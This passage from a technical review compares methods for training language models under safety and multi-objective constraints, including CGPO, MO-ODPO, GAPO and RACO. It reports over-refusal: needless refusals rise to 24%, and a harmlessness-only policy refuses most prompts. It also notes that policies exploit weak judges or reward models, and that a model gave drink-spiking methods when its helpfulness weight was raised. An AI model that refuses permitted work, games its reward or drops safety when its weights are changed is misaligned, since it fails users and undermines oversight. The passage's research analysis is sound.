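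Their optimistic method uses the latest change to predict the next one. In the language-model experiments, it replaces the current gradient $g_t$ in the multiplier update with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. In the earlier example, the excess cost went from $+0.4$ to $-0.2$. The corrected value is $2 \times (-0.2) - 0.4 = -0.8$, so with a step size of 0.5 the multiplier would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 instead of 1.1. The cost is dropping quickly, so the method relaxes the penalty sooner. (The actual implementation updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive.)

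Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the best one, with the error shrinking by a constant factor at each step. This last-iterate convergence removes the need for a mixture, so the guarantee applies to the model a developer would deploy. For neural networks, the theorem is weaker and guarantees only that the last policy ends up near the best one. It also assumes that every possible response has at least some minimum probability, which would be extremely small for long responses.

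In a toy problem with two actions, the riskier action earns more reward, but the policy may choose it at most 30% of the time. With a step size of 0.6, the ordinary method never settled and the optimistic one did. A linear approximation suggests that the ordinary updates would also settle with a step size below about 0.24. Optimism seems to help here by allowing larger steps.

The test on Alpaca-7B has the same limitation. Li and colleagues chose large steps to make the ordinary method unstable, with a multiplier step size of 0.5 and a policy learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. For Safe RLHF's own model, Wei and colleagues list values of 0.04 and about $10^{-5}$. With the larger steps, the optimistic method met the safety limit and scored better on both reward and safety. This shows that the optimistic method is more stable, but not that it beats a well-tuned ordinary method.

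A developer can also avoid oscillation by training the policy almost to completion before each change to the multiplier, but this takes a lot of compute. One-shot methods instead use the closed-form optimum to calculate the multiplier first, then train the policy once. Li and colleagues note that this calculation assumes training can reach that optimum, which may not be true for a neural network.

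### Floors for secondary objectives and other groups

A limit can also be a minimum. Multi-Objective Preference Optimization (MOPO), from Agnihotri and colleagues, maximises people's preference for the policy's responses on one primary objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping preference on each secondary objective above a minimum. Each minimum has its own multiplier, which rises while the policy falls short of it.

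MOPO is offline, so it estimates these preferences from stored data. An overestimate would make a policy seem to meet a floor that it misses. MOPO therefore reweights the data, within a set KL divergence, to make the estimate for each secondary objective as low as possible, and requires this pessimistic estimate to meet the floor. Errors in the primary objective matter less, since optimising it only requires identifying which responses are better.

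Because the right floors are hard to choose in advance, MOPO resets them during training to a fraction of what a recent policy achieved. This makes the floors easier to set but weakens them. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy scores 0.6, the next floor is 0.54. If the policy drops to that level, the following floor is 0.486, and after ten resets it could be as low as 0.21. A fixed floor is therefore better for a developer with a firm minimum.

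Agnihotri and colleagues trained phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on three objectives. MOPO scored clearly higher than the strongest baseline, Rewards-in-Context, on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.18) and humour (0.22 against 0.07). It scored slightly lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.20), so it did not dominate that baseline in this test.

The preferences can also come from different groups of people. Latham and Moharrami consider a policy that maximises reward for its main users while guaranteeing a minimum average reward for a protected group. They point out that when any limit is learned from comparisons, the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary, because preferences depend only on reward gaps. A developer can't tell from comparisons alone whether a group's average reward is above 2, but can tell whether it is higher than under the reference policy, so a limit on the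 improvement is well defined. The arbitrary zero point may also partly explain why the limits in PD-DPO's experiments were hard to interpret.

Like any limit on an average, the minimum can be met even when results on some prompts are bad. The group could also do badly overall if the mix of prompts changes after deployment.

With a single limit, Latham and Moharrami's algorithm needs no step size. A higher multiplier never reduces the protected group's estimated reward, so the algorithm can find the right multiplier by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. It also raises the required minimum by the largest likely error in the reward estimates, so that the final policy meets the true minimum with high probability. The algorithm requires exact averages over all responses, which are feasible to compute for a short list of candidates but not for free text. The halving guarantee doesn't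 extend to several limits at once.

The experiment used a simpler update and two stored responses per prompt, with helpfulness as the constrained objective. The shortfall in estimated helpfulness dropped from 0.24 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data. The experiment didn't involve training a language model, and the same estimated rewards were used to set the policy and to measure the shortfall.

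### Does CGPO save tuning?

Xu and colleagues say that CGPO avoids the extensive tuning that primal-dual methods need, because it has no multipliers to learn. There is some support for this in PD-DPO, whose adjustable version has five settings for its one multiplier: a starting value, a step size, a minimum, a maximum and the limit itself. The step size can be especially hard to set. In their experiment, Latham and Moharrami used a rule that scaled it by 100 to 10,000, depending on the distance from the limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that passing multipliers through a tanh function slowed their updates in one baseline, so they stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraints. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* also lists weak enforcement and oscillation as common faults of penalty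 methods.

However, CGPO also has many settings. Developers must choose a KL cap, batch size and number of responses per prompt for each task, as well as weights for combining the tasks. They also need judges accurate enough to give a pass or fail. Xu and colleagues compared CGPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and with DPO, but not with a method that uses multipliers, so they didn't test the claim about tuning, although it is plausible.

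Without multipliers, a developer also can't choose a tolerance. If a company can accept needless refusals in 2% of conversations but not in 10%, a primal-dual method can use 2% as its limit. CODPO can reject any refusal that its judge marks as a failure, however rare refusals have become. Changing a limit usually requires more training, although *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes making the trade-off while a frozen model writes its responses.

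The multipliers also provide information that CODPO doesn't. If the multiplier for refusals settles at 3 and the one for overlong answers at 0.1, relaxing the refusal limit by one percentage point would improve the objective about 30 times as much as relaxing the length limit by the same amount. A multiplier of zero means that the limit isn't holding the objective back, and one that keeps rising suggests that the policy can't meet the limit. In CODPO, an impossible requirement shows up only as a growing number of skipped prompts.

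A strict rule is simpler for requirements that allow no failures, where these advantages matter little. A developer could also combine the two approaches. Judges would still sort the responses, but CODPO would rank them by $r - \lambda c$ instead of $r$, where $c$ might be 1 for an overlong answer. The developer could then update $\lambda$ using the average $c$ of the new samples, with almost no extra work.

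With this combination, the policy could swing back and forth as $\lambda$ changes, because CODPO's pairs record only which reply ranks higher. If both replies in the two-reply example passed the judges, the safe one would win every pair with $\lambda$ just above 0.3 and lose every pair with $\lambda$ just below it. Choosing the preferred reply at random, with the Bradley–Terry probability for the gap in $r - \lambda c$, would make the change gradual. None of these papers tests either version.

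## Balancing many objectives in one model

A general-purpose assistant has to solve maths problems, chat, follow formatting instructions and turn down dangerous requests. Many of these goals apply to different prompts. For example, hardly any prompt calls for both a correct answer to an arithmetic question and a refusal to help with a bomb. Developers can handle such goals separately by sorting the prompts. Other goals conflict on the same prompt, for example when a more complete summary is also a longer one. Sorting doesn't resolve these conflicts, so someone has to decide how much each goal counts.

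### Sorting prompts into tasks

CGPO divides its training prompts into groups, called tasks, that don't overlap. Xu and colleagues argue against the common practice of scoring every prompt with the same weighted mix of reward models, because each goal then loses some progress to scores that have little to do with the prompt. In CGPO, each task has its own reward model, judges and training settings. The experiments used five tasks:

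| Task | Training prompts | Reward model | Judges that only this task uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Public chat datasets, trivia and school science questions | Helpfulness | Factuality |
| Instruction following | Synthetic prompts with formatting rules | Helpfulness | Formatting |
| Maths and coding | Public problem sets | Helpfulness | Final answer, unit tests |
| Engagement | Real conversations with chatbots | Engagement | None |
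| Harmful intent | Adversarial prompts that people wrote for the purpose | Safety | Safety |

The false refusal judge and the style judge each cover two tasks. Three tasks share a reward model because their goals tend to go together, and Xu and colleagues expected one model trained on the combined data to perform better than three separate ones.

The engagement task trains the model to write responses that users like. The researchers first trained a model to predict likes, using a million interactions between people and a chatbot on social media. They then used its predictions to build preference pairs and trained the engagement reward model on those pairs. The same kind of predictor also measured engagement in the final evaluation, so a high score shows that the policy learned to write responses the predictor scores highly, though real users may react differently.

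Tasks with precise judges, such as maths and coding, get a looser KL limit and more samples per prompt than general chat. This makes sense because a policy that can move far from the reference policy has more room to exploit a weak judge. The paper does not give the limits or sample counts.

At every training step, CGPO goes through the tasks one at a time. It samples prompts and responses for task $l$, applies that task's judges and reward model, and calculates the gradient $g_l$, the direction in which to change the parameters to improve that task. It then adds the gradients together, using weights $\rho_l$ that the developer chose in advance:

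$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{l=1}^{5} \rho_l\, g_l$$

All five tasks therefore change the same network, and training on one can still undo progress on another. Xu and colleagues argue that a large enough model could do as well as possible on both safe and unsafe prompts. In their CODPO run, however, safety violations fell from 3% to 1% while needless refusals rose from 16% to 24%, which suggests that training on harmful prompts also made the model refuse more ordinary ones.

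It is also unclear how much the sorting contributes, because the PPO baseline used one reward model for all prompts and also had no judges. When the researchers removed the judges from CGPO but kept the tasks separate, scores on some coding tests still fell sharply, so separating the tasks was not enough to prevent the drop.

### Task weights and misfiled prompts

Sorting removes the need to weight the reward models on each prompt, but developers still have to weight the tasks. Xu and colleagues don't report the weights they used, and they suggest adapting the weights automatically as future work. Searching for good weights by hand would take many runs, since there are 126 ways to weight five tasks using positive multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1.

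A task's influence on the update depends on the length of its gradient as well as its weight. If the safety gradient is four times as long as the chat gradient, safety contributes four times as much to the update when the weights are equal. With CODPO, a task's influence can also depend on how many prompts it skips because they produce no preference pair. Suppose that a maths batch has 200 prompts and no response passes on 120 of them. Averaging the loss over all 200 prompts gives a gradient only 40% as long as averaging over the 80 that produced a pair. If the loss is averaged over all prompts, the maths task gains influence as the policy improves and skips fewer of them, even though its weight stays the same.

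Developers can sort prompts into tasks when they collect them, or have a language model sort them using a definition of each task. Either way, a prompt put in the wrong task is judged by the wrong rules. If a request for bomb-making instructions ends up in general chat, the false refusal judge fails a proper refusal and no safety judge fails the instructions, so CODPO may train the policy to give the instructions instead of refusing. If a harmless question is filed under harmful intent, the safety reward model may score a refusal above a useful answer.

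Even an accurate classifier can assign many wrong prompts to a rare category. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and a classifier recognises 95% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. The harmful-intent task then receives 950 harmful prompts and 1,980 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its prompts don't belong there. The remaining 50 harmful prompts go to other tasks. Xu and colleagues avoided much of this by building most tasks from separate datasets, but a developer who sorts real user traffic can't do that. They also didn't test the effect of assigning some prompts to the wrong task.

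Some prompts belong to two tasks. A request to write malware, for example, is a coding problem with harmful intent, and if it is treated only as coding, a working program passes. A developer could run the safety judge on every task, but this would require more computation and wrongly fail more responses.

### Writing the weights into the prompt

When goals compete on the same prompt, different users may want different compromises. An early answer was MODPO, which extended offline DPO to several objectives in 2023. It uses reward models to account for the other objectives in the DPO loss, and it trains a separate model for each set of weights. The number of models grows quickly. With $K$ objectives and weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1, the number of possible weightings is

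$$\binom{10 + K - 1}{K - 1}$$

That is 11 for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, instead train one model that reads the weights as part of its prompt. Their method, Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), works like this:

1. For each training prompt, draw random weights that add up to 1 and round them to one decimal place.
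2. Put the weights in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. Sample two responses from the current policy, which sees the weights.
4. Score both responses on every objective, using reward models that see only the original prompt.
5. Add up each response's scores using the weights, mark the response with the higher total as preferred, and apply the ordinary DPO loss.

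Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, while B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A wins by 0.76 to 0.56. With the weights reversed, B wins by 0.74 to 0.34. The policy therefore has to use the weights in its prompt to tell which response is better, so it learns to follow them.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven they are. With two objectives and $\alpha = 1$, every split is equally likely, so one objective gets more than 90% of the weight in 20% of draws. This rises to 41% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and falls to about 10% with $\alpha = 1.5$.

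Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, XS and XXS, on two benchmarks, each with two competing objectives. The objectives for Anthropic-HH are helpfulness and harmlessness. For TL;DR, which uses Reddit posts, they are the overall quality of a summary and its faithfulness to the post. Short summaries tend to score higher on faithfulness, and comprehensive ones tend to score higher on quality.

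The researchers compared MO-ODPO with four other methods that can adjust to new weights:

- Rewarded Soups trains one specialist per objective with reinforcement learning, then averages the specialists' parameters according to the weights.
- ODPO Soups does the same with specialists trained by online DPO.
- P-MORL writes the weights into the prompt, like MO-ODPO, but trains with reinforcement learning.
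- Rewards-in-Context writes target scores into the prompt and fine-tunes the model on selected responses.

Gupta and colleagues tested each method at all 11 weightings. They report that MO-ODPO's front dominated those of every other method except ODPO Soups, an exception the abstract omits. The specialists in ODPO Soups each scored highest on one objective but badly on the other, and Gupta and colleagues judged these trade-offs worse overall than MO-ODPO's. MO-ODPO also performed about as well as separate online DPO models trained for five fixed weightings, which together took 2.5 times as much computation.

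These scores come from the reward models used in training, which the policies may have learned to exploit. The researchers therefore also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses. A method won on a prompt only if it was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than the baselines'. It was lowest against P-MORL, which also puts the weights in the prompt, so some of MO-ODPO's strength may come from doing this.

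MO-ODPO also produced longer responses. When the researchers subtracted 0.002 from the reward for every token, MO-ODPO stayed ahead, but the curves moved much closer together. Responses could be up to 128 tokens long, so the penalty could reach about a quarter of the reward scale. Each result comes from one training run, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

A poor choice of $\alpha$ made the policy much less adjustable. On Anthropic-HH, low values produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On TL;DR, high values produced a policy that gave much the same compromise whatever the weights. The best settings were 1.0 for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for TL;DR. The policy rarely trains on balanced weightings when $\alpha$ is low, or on extreme ones when it is high, but this doesn't explain why low values caused problems on one benchmark and high values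 on the other. A developer would therefore need to test several values on each new set of objectives.

Adjustable weights are also risky when one of the objectives is safety. In one example from the paper, someone asks how to spike a girl's drink. The MO-ODPO model refuses when the helpfulness weight is 0.2, but at 0.8 it lists ways to do it and then warns against it. Anyone who can change the weights can weaken the safety training. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weights guide the model's behaviour but don't guarantee it.

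A developer could combine MO-ODPO with CODPO by having the judges remove unsafe responses first and using the weights only to rank the rest. An unsafe response would then be marked as preferred only if a judge made a mistake, whatever weights were in the prompt. None of these papers tests this combination.

### When gradients conflict

A developer can calculate a gradient for each objective, instead of combining the objectives' scores, and look for an update that improves all of them. The gradients can conflict, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose objective 1 improves fastest in the direction $u_1 = (4, 1)$ and objective 2 in the direction $u_2 = (-1, 1)$. A small step in direction $d$ changes objective $i$ in proportion to $u_i \cdot d$. Since $u_1 \cdot u_2 = -4 + 1 = -3$, a small step in the best direction for either objective makes the other worse.

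The average of the two directions is $(1.5, 1)$, which improves objective 1 by 7 units and worsens objective 2 by 0.5. Yet the direction $(0, 1)$ improves both. Several methods try to find such directions:

| Update | Direction | Change in objective 1 | Change in objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | (1.5, 1) | +7.0 | −0.5 |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | (0.13, 0.47) | +1.0 | +0.3 |
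| CAGrad, $c = 0.4$ | (0.99, 1.51) | +5.5 | +0.5 |

The learning rate sets the length of the actual step, so the balance between the two changes matters more than their size.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) updates the model using the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. If that average has zero length, no small step improves every objective, and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, every objective with a positive weight improves at the same rate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that this can hold back an objective with a lot of room to improve when another is close to its best.

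Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ before applying the MGDA rule, which makes objectives with longer gradients improve faster. In the example, the gradients have lengths $\sqrt{17}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, so objective 1 improves about 2.9 times as fast as objective 2 with $p = 1$, and 8.5 times as fast with $p = 2$. This assumes that a long gradient means the objective needs work, but multiplying a reward model's scores by ten also makes the gradient ten times longer.

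GAPO is online because it builds on PPO, which samples new responses from the current policy. It doesn't use preference pairs, although Li and colleagues say the same idea would work with DPO. They trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Higher scores are better, and the last column gives the share of responses counted as harmless.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
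|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| PPO for helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| PPO for harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

GAPO beat MGDA on both objectives, but at least 16% of its responses still counted as harmful. Improving both objectives with each update doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. The policy trained only for harmlessness was much safer, but it achieved this by refusing most prompts.

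To save memory, the researchers calculated the conflict between objectives using only the gradients of the model's last layer. The guarantee that each small step improves every objective relies on gradients for all the parameters that change, so conflicts in earlier layers could go unnoticed.

A version called P-GAPO lets users choose a weight for each objective. It scales the gradients to the same length and adds them using those weights, which gives up the guarantee. In the two-parameter example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce an update that makes objective 2 worse.

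### Respecting the user's weights

Chen and colleagues try to keep both the weights and the protection against conflict. Their offline method, RACO, calculates a separate DPO loss for each objective from stored pairs and doesn't need a reward model. It builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which starts from the weighted average of the gradients and moves the update towards whichever objective would gain least. The setting $c$ limits the length of this correction to a fraction of the average's length. In the example above, the correction makes objective 2 gain 0.5 instead of losing 0.5, while the gain on objective 1 drops from 7 to 5.5.

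CAGrad's correction can put too much weight on an objective the user cares little about. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the user gives two objectives weights of 0.05 and 0.95, but the correction gives the first a weight of 0.69. RACO caps each weight in the correction at the user's weight, so the first falls to 0.05 while the second stays at 0.31. The correction then mostly helps the objective the user prefers.

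In this example, the weighted loss after one step was 0.39 for RACO, 0.44 for CAGrad and 0.42 for ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss. After 100 steps, however, it was 0.22 for RACO and 0.20 for ordinary gradient descent. RACO did better on the first objective and worse on the second, so by then the two methods differed mainly in how they balanced the objectives.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is a stationary point of the weighted loss, meaning that the gradient is zero there. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss is a search for the same points. RACO may take a better route, or reach a different stationary point in a large network, but the convergence theorem doesn't show that it finds trade-offs that a weighted loss can't. The proof also assumes exact gradients, whereas Chen and colleagues estimated them from small batches in their experiments.

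No method can satisfy both objectives on a pair that they rank in opposite ways. In the paper's summarisation data, annotators judged quality and the shorter summary counted as more concise. The two objectives disagreed on 60% of the 92,858 examples. If quality has a weight of 0.8 and $m$ is the DPO margin in favour of the better summary, the combined loss on such a pair is

$$-0.8 \log \sigma(m) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-m)$$

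This is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, or $m \approx 1.39$. This minimum is a compromise between conflicting preferences on the pair, and a different update rule can't remove the conflict.

The same limit applies to the paper's measure of success. For each objective, Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two stored summaries and convert the gap into a score between 0 and 1. On a conflicting pair, the quality and conciseness scores add up to 1, so both averages can rise only if the model does better on pairs where the objectives agree.

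The experiments compared RACO with a plain weighted DPO loss and AMoPO, another offline method. With a quality weight of 0.8, every method improved quality on Llama 3.1 8B, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Across five weightings, RACO reached the best Pareto front on both Llama and Qwen3-4B.

The results for safety were more mixed. The researchers trained four Qwen and Gemma models of about 4 billion parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-5.1 judged RACO's responses against those from the two baselines. RACO won 79% of comparisons in one setting for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but won less than half in at least six of the 24 settings. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-5.1 was told to put harmlessness first, while RACO often gave up a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means RACO would be a poor choice for a developer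 who puts harmlessness first.

RACO needs tuning too. The researchers chose $c = 0.4$ for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models, 0.7 for the Gemma one, and 0.8 for models without instruction tuning.

### Choosing which objective to label

Each new objective also needs labels, so judging every response pair on five objectives takes five judgements per pair. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) choose each pair together with the objective to label it on, so a pair may get a harmlessness label but no helpfulness label.

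The method, OGC-DPO, trains a small predictor for each objective $k$. For every candidate pair, the predictor estimates the probability $p_k$ that the first response would win on that objective. The policy's own DPO margin gives a similar probability, $q$. The method then scores each possible label by

$$|q - p_k| \times \text{novelty}$$

The novelty term is larger if training on the pair would change the policy in a direction that earlier labels for that objective haven't covered.

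Suppose $q = 0.6$, and the predictors give the first response a 90% chance of winning on helpfulness and a 20% chance on harmlessness. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.4, so if novelty is equal, the method requests the harmlessness label first. At least one gap would be 0.35 or more for any $q$, because the two predictions are 0.7 apart and the policy can't match both. Conflicting pairs therefore tend to score higher without a special rule for them.

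The researchers ran six rounds of training. In each round, the current policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 possible pairs. Reward models, rather than people, then supplied 300 labels. The researchers trained the policy on these labels for three epochs, using RACO's update rule to combine the objectives' gradients. Training was online, but the responses were refreshed only once per round. With two objectives and an even split of labels, the policy would receive 57 updates per round.

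Vu and colleagues compared OGC-DPO with random selection and two other selection methods, using three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and datasets with two, four and five objectives. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine settings. It had the best score on the weakest objective in seven settings, and the highest win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4o, in six.

OGC-DPO's advantage varied a lot. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with two objectives, Qwen3.5-9B reached an average reward of 10.72 with OGC-DPO and 9.37 with random selection, the next best method. On HelpSteer, with five objectives, OGC-DPO led the next best method by only 0.05 to 0.23 points, with average scores between 68 and 70. Scores differed by about as much between evaluation seeds, and the researchers don't report repeating the training. The large gains were therefore limited to the tests with two objectives,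 and there is little evidence of a useful advantage with five.

The study also tested whether developers should discard conflicting pairs, as some methods do. Vu and colleagues prevented OGC-DPO from choosing them and used the same number of labels on other pairs. Average reward fell in all nine settings, most clearly on PKU-SafeRLHF. The policy can learn from a conflicting pair how improving on one objective worsens another, which it can't learn from pairs where the objectives agree.

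Not every conflict is useful, though. In one example, both responses refuse to give out a senator's home address. One scores 0.25 higher for helpfulness and the other 2.69 higher for harmlessness, but these differences come from their wording. In a more useful pair, one response gives an address and the other refuses. A developer could ignore conflicts in which the reward gaps are small, but the study didn't test this.

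For CODPO, with its automatic judges, this kind of selection would matter mainly if one of the objectives required human judgement.

### How many objectives have researchers tested?

The abstract of the CGPO paper describes the framework as reaching a Pareto-optimal point "across an extremely large number of objectives". The experiments had five tasks, three reward models and seven constraints, and each prompt had only one reward score to maximise. Studies of goals that compete on the same prompt have used few objectives as well:

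| Method | Training | Scores that compete on one prompt | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGPO | Online | One, plus pass-or-fail judges | 70 billion parameters |
| MO-ODPO | Online | Two | PaLM 2 XS and XXS |
| GAPO | Online | Two | 7 billion parameters |
| RACO | Offline | Two | 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| OGC-DPO | Online, in six rounds | Two, four or five | 3 to 9 billion parameters |

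Even these counts can exaggerate the difficulty. If objectives were independent and each was equally likely to favour either response, they would conflict on 50% of pairs with two objectives, 87.5% with four and about 94% with five. Vu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which has four objectives: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Only 29 to 44% of the selected pairs were in conflict, even though the selection rule favours conflicts, so the objectives evidently overlap a great deal. Balancing them is probably easier than balancing two strongly opposed objectives.

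CGPO makes it easy to add goals that belong to new kinds of prompt. To add a sixth task, a developer has to supply its prompts, judges and weight, but doesn't have to blend its reward with the others. However, all the tasks share one network, so any two might interfere with each other. Five tasks form 10 such pairs, and 50 would form 1,225. Xu and colleagues didn't test how performance changes as the number of tasks grows. They also don't report results for different task weights, so their experiments can't show that CGPO reached the Pareto front, even for five tasks.

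## Choosing the starting model and how often to resample

A policy can learn from its own responses only if some are good enough to prefer. CODPO skips a prompt when no response passes, so a weak starting model wastes much of the sampling. Some developers therefore begin with a short warm-up of offline DPO on stored preference pairs. They also have to choose how many updates to make before sampling new training responses from the latest policy.

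### Warming up with offline DPO

Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on good sample responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then warmed it up with 3,000 DPO updates, on the same preference data they used to train their reward models, before giving it 600 online updates. They expected online training alone to make poor use of the responses in that data. DPO trains the policy on those responses directly, whereas the reward models only score what the policy writes during online training.

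The warm-up made passing responses easier to find on some tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the fine-tuned model solved 9% when the prompt contained no worked examples. The warm-up model solved 15%, and a model with 14,000 DPO updates solved 59%. If all the problems were equally hard, the fine-tuned model would solve 31% of them at least once in four samples, the warm-up model 48%, and the model with 14,000 updates 97%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, all three models scored 44 or 45%, so DPO would hardly have changed how often CODPO found a correct answer.

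To test the warm-up, Xu and colleagues ran the online stage from each of these three models. Starting from the warm-up model gave better results than starting from the fine-tuned model on every benchmark except GSM8K. The run from the heavily trained DPO model began with the highest scores but finished no higher than the other two. Late in training, its scores fell markedly on helpfulness, MATH, school science questions and coding with worked examples.

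Xu and colleagues suggest that heavy DPO training makes the policy "soft-greedy", which leaves it less room to explore. If a policy chooses one of two approaches 99% of the time, all four samples use the same approach on 96% of prompts. If it chooses that approach 73% of the time, this happens on only 29% of prompts.

The experiment used CGPO's policy-gradient rule, so it is only indirect evidence about CODPO. Low variety in the responses would probably hurt CODPO too, because its DPO term has no effect when the two responses are the same. Changing the starting model also changed the reference policy, since CGPO measures drift from the model that begins online training. With only three starting points, the best warm-up length could be well above or below 3,000 updates.

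*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, gives some independent support for a warm-up. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a 7-billion-parameter model that started from DPO did better overall than one that started from supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on only the preferred responses in the DPO data lowered every score, so the training evidently needed the contrast with the rejected ones.

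### When stored responses work better than fresh ones

How much a warm-up helps depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO for two rounds. Each round used either stored responses from other models or responses the policy had just generated. The prompts were the same, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

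| Responses in rounds 1 and 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through RLHF, did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, did best with stored responses in the first round and its own in the second, which is the order CGPO uses. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, always did better with stored responses.

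Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the policy's own responses are too poor to teach it much about what people prefer, so it needs varied examples. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it benefits more from high-quality responses. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than the stored responses but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr reached 13.5% with the Llama 3 responses and 20.8% with the stored ones. After a first round on stored responses, Zephyr did better with the Llama 3 responses (29.3%) than with more stored ones (23.8%), and best with its own (33.3%).

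The paper also gives a test for which stage a model is in. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of two responses from the model with each of two stored responses. If the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the model is in the second stage and should train on its own responses. The paper's printed formula for the score counts the stored responses' wins instead, which contradicts its own algorithm and results. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 prompts and estimate that the test takes about 3% of the computation needed for one pass through the training data.

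The test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases, covering five models at three points in training each. Llama 3 started with a score of 62%, Zephyr with 40% and Phi-2 with 23%. After one round on stored responses, Zephyr's score rose to 66%. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses, when it scored 58% but stored responses still worked better. GPT-4 preferred Zephyr's responses only 46% of the time, so PairRM may have overrated them. Some of the correct picks rest on tiny differences, such as 5.7% against 5.6% for Phi-2.

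Each model in this study wrote all its responses at the start of a round, which then took roughly 480 updates (about 61,000 prompts at 128 pairs per update). As the round went on, the model was therefore training on responses from an increasingly outdated version of itself. The results don't show whether weak models would also do badly with frequent resampling.

A developer using CODPO could run the same test and compare how often the two sets of responses pass the judges. If the stored responses pass much more often, a warm-up is probably worthwhile, though it would also carry any faults in the stored labels into the online run.

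### What happens as responses age

The verdict on an old response stays correct as the policy changes. For example, a wrong answer to a maths problem is still wrong 100 updates later. But DPO on old responses keeps training the policy against mistakes it has almost stopped making.

In the earlier worked example, the rejected response was about a twentieth as likely as under the reference policy, but the pair's weight in the update had fallen only from 0.5 to 0.38. CODPO's likelihood term also keeps pulling the policy towards the best response from an older version of the policy, even if the current version usually produces a better one.

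Older responses cause a further problem for policy-gradient methods, which are derived for responses sampled from the current policy. To correct for the mismatch, these methods often weight each older response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few responses with very large weights can then dominate the update, whereas the DPO loss has no such weights.

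In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how training on older samples affects performance on a summarisation task. They made between 1 and 64 updates on each batch of samples before drawing another, in runs of 256 updates. With 64 updates per batch, the policy generated new responses only four times per run. PPO did about as well with two updates per batch as with one, but got worse as the number rose. Online DPO was the most robust to older samples, and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with 64 updates per batch.

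Its robustness doesn't seem to come simply from sampling two responses per prompt. Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried sampling two and fine-tuning on the better one, but this worked badly with old responses. Larger policies were more robust to old responses, and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters got close to the best results even with 64 updates per batch. A larger reward model didn't help.

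### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

Lanchantin and colleagues compared refresh intervals on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate runs for maths and chat. The maths runs resemble CODPO with a single judge. A program checks the answers, and each training pair combines a random correct response with a random wrong one. In the chat runs, a reward model chooses the best and worst responses. The table gives accuracy on two maths tests and scores assigned by GPT-4o on two chat benchmarks. As before, $s$ is the number of updates between refreshes.

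| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
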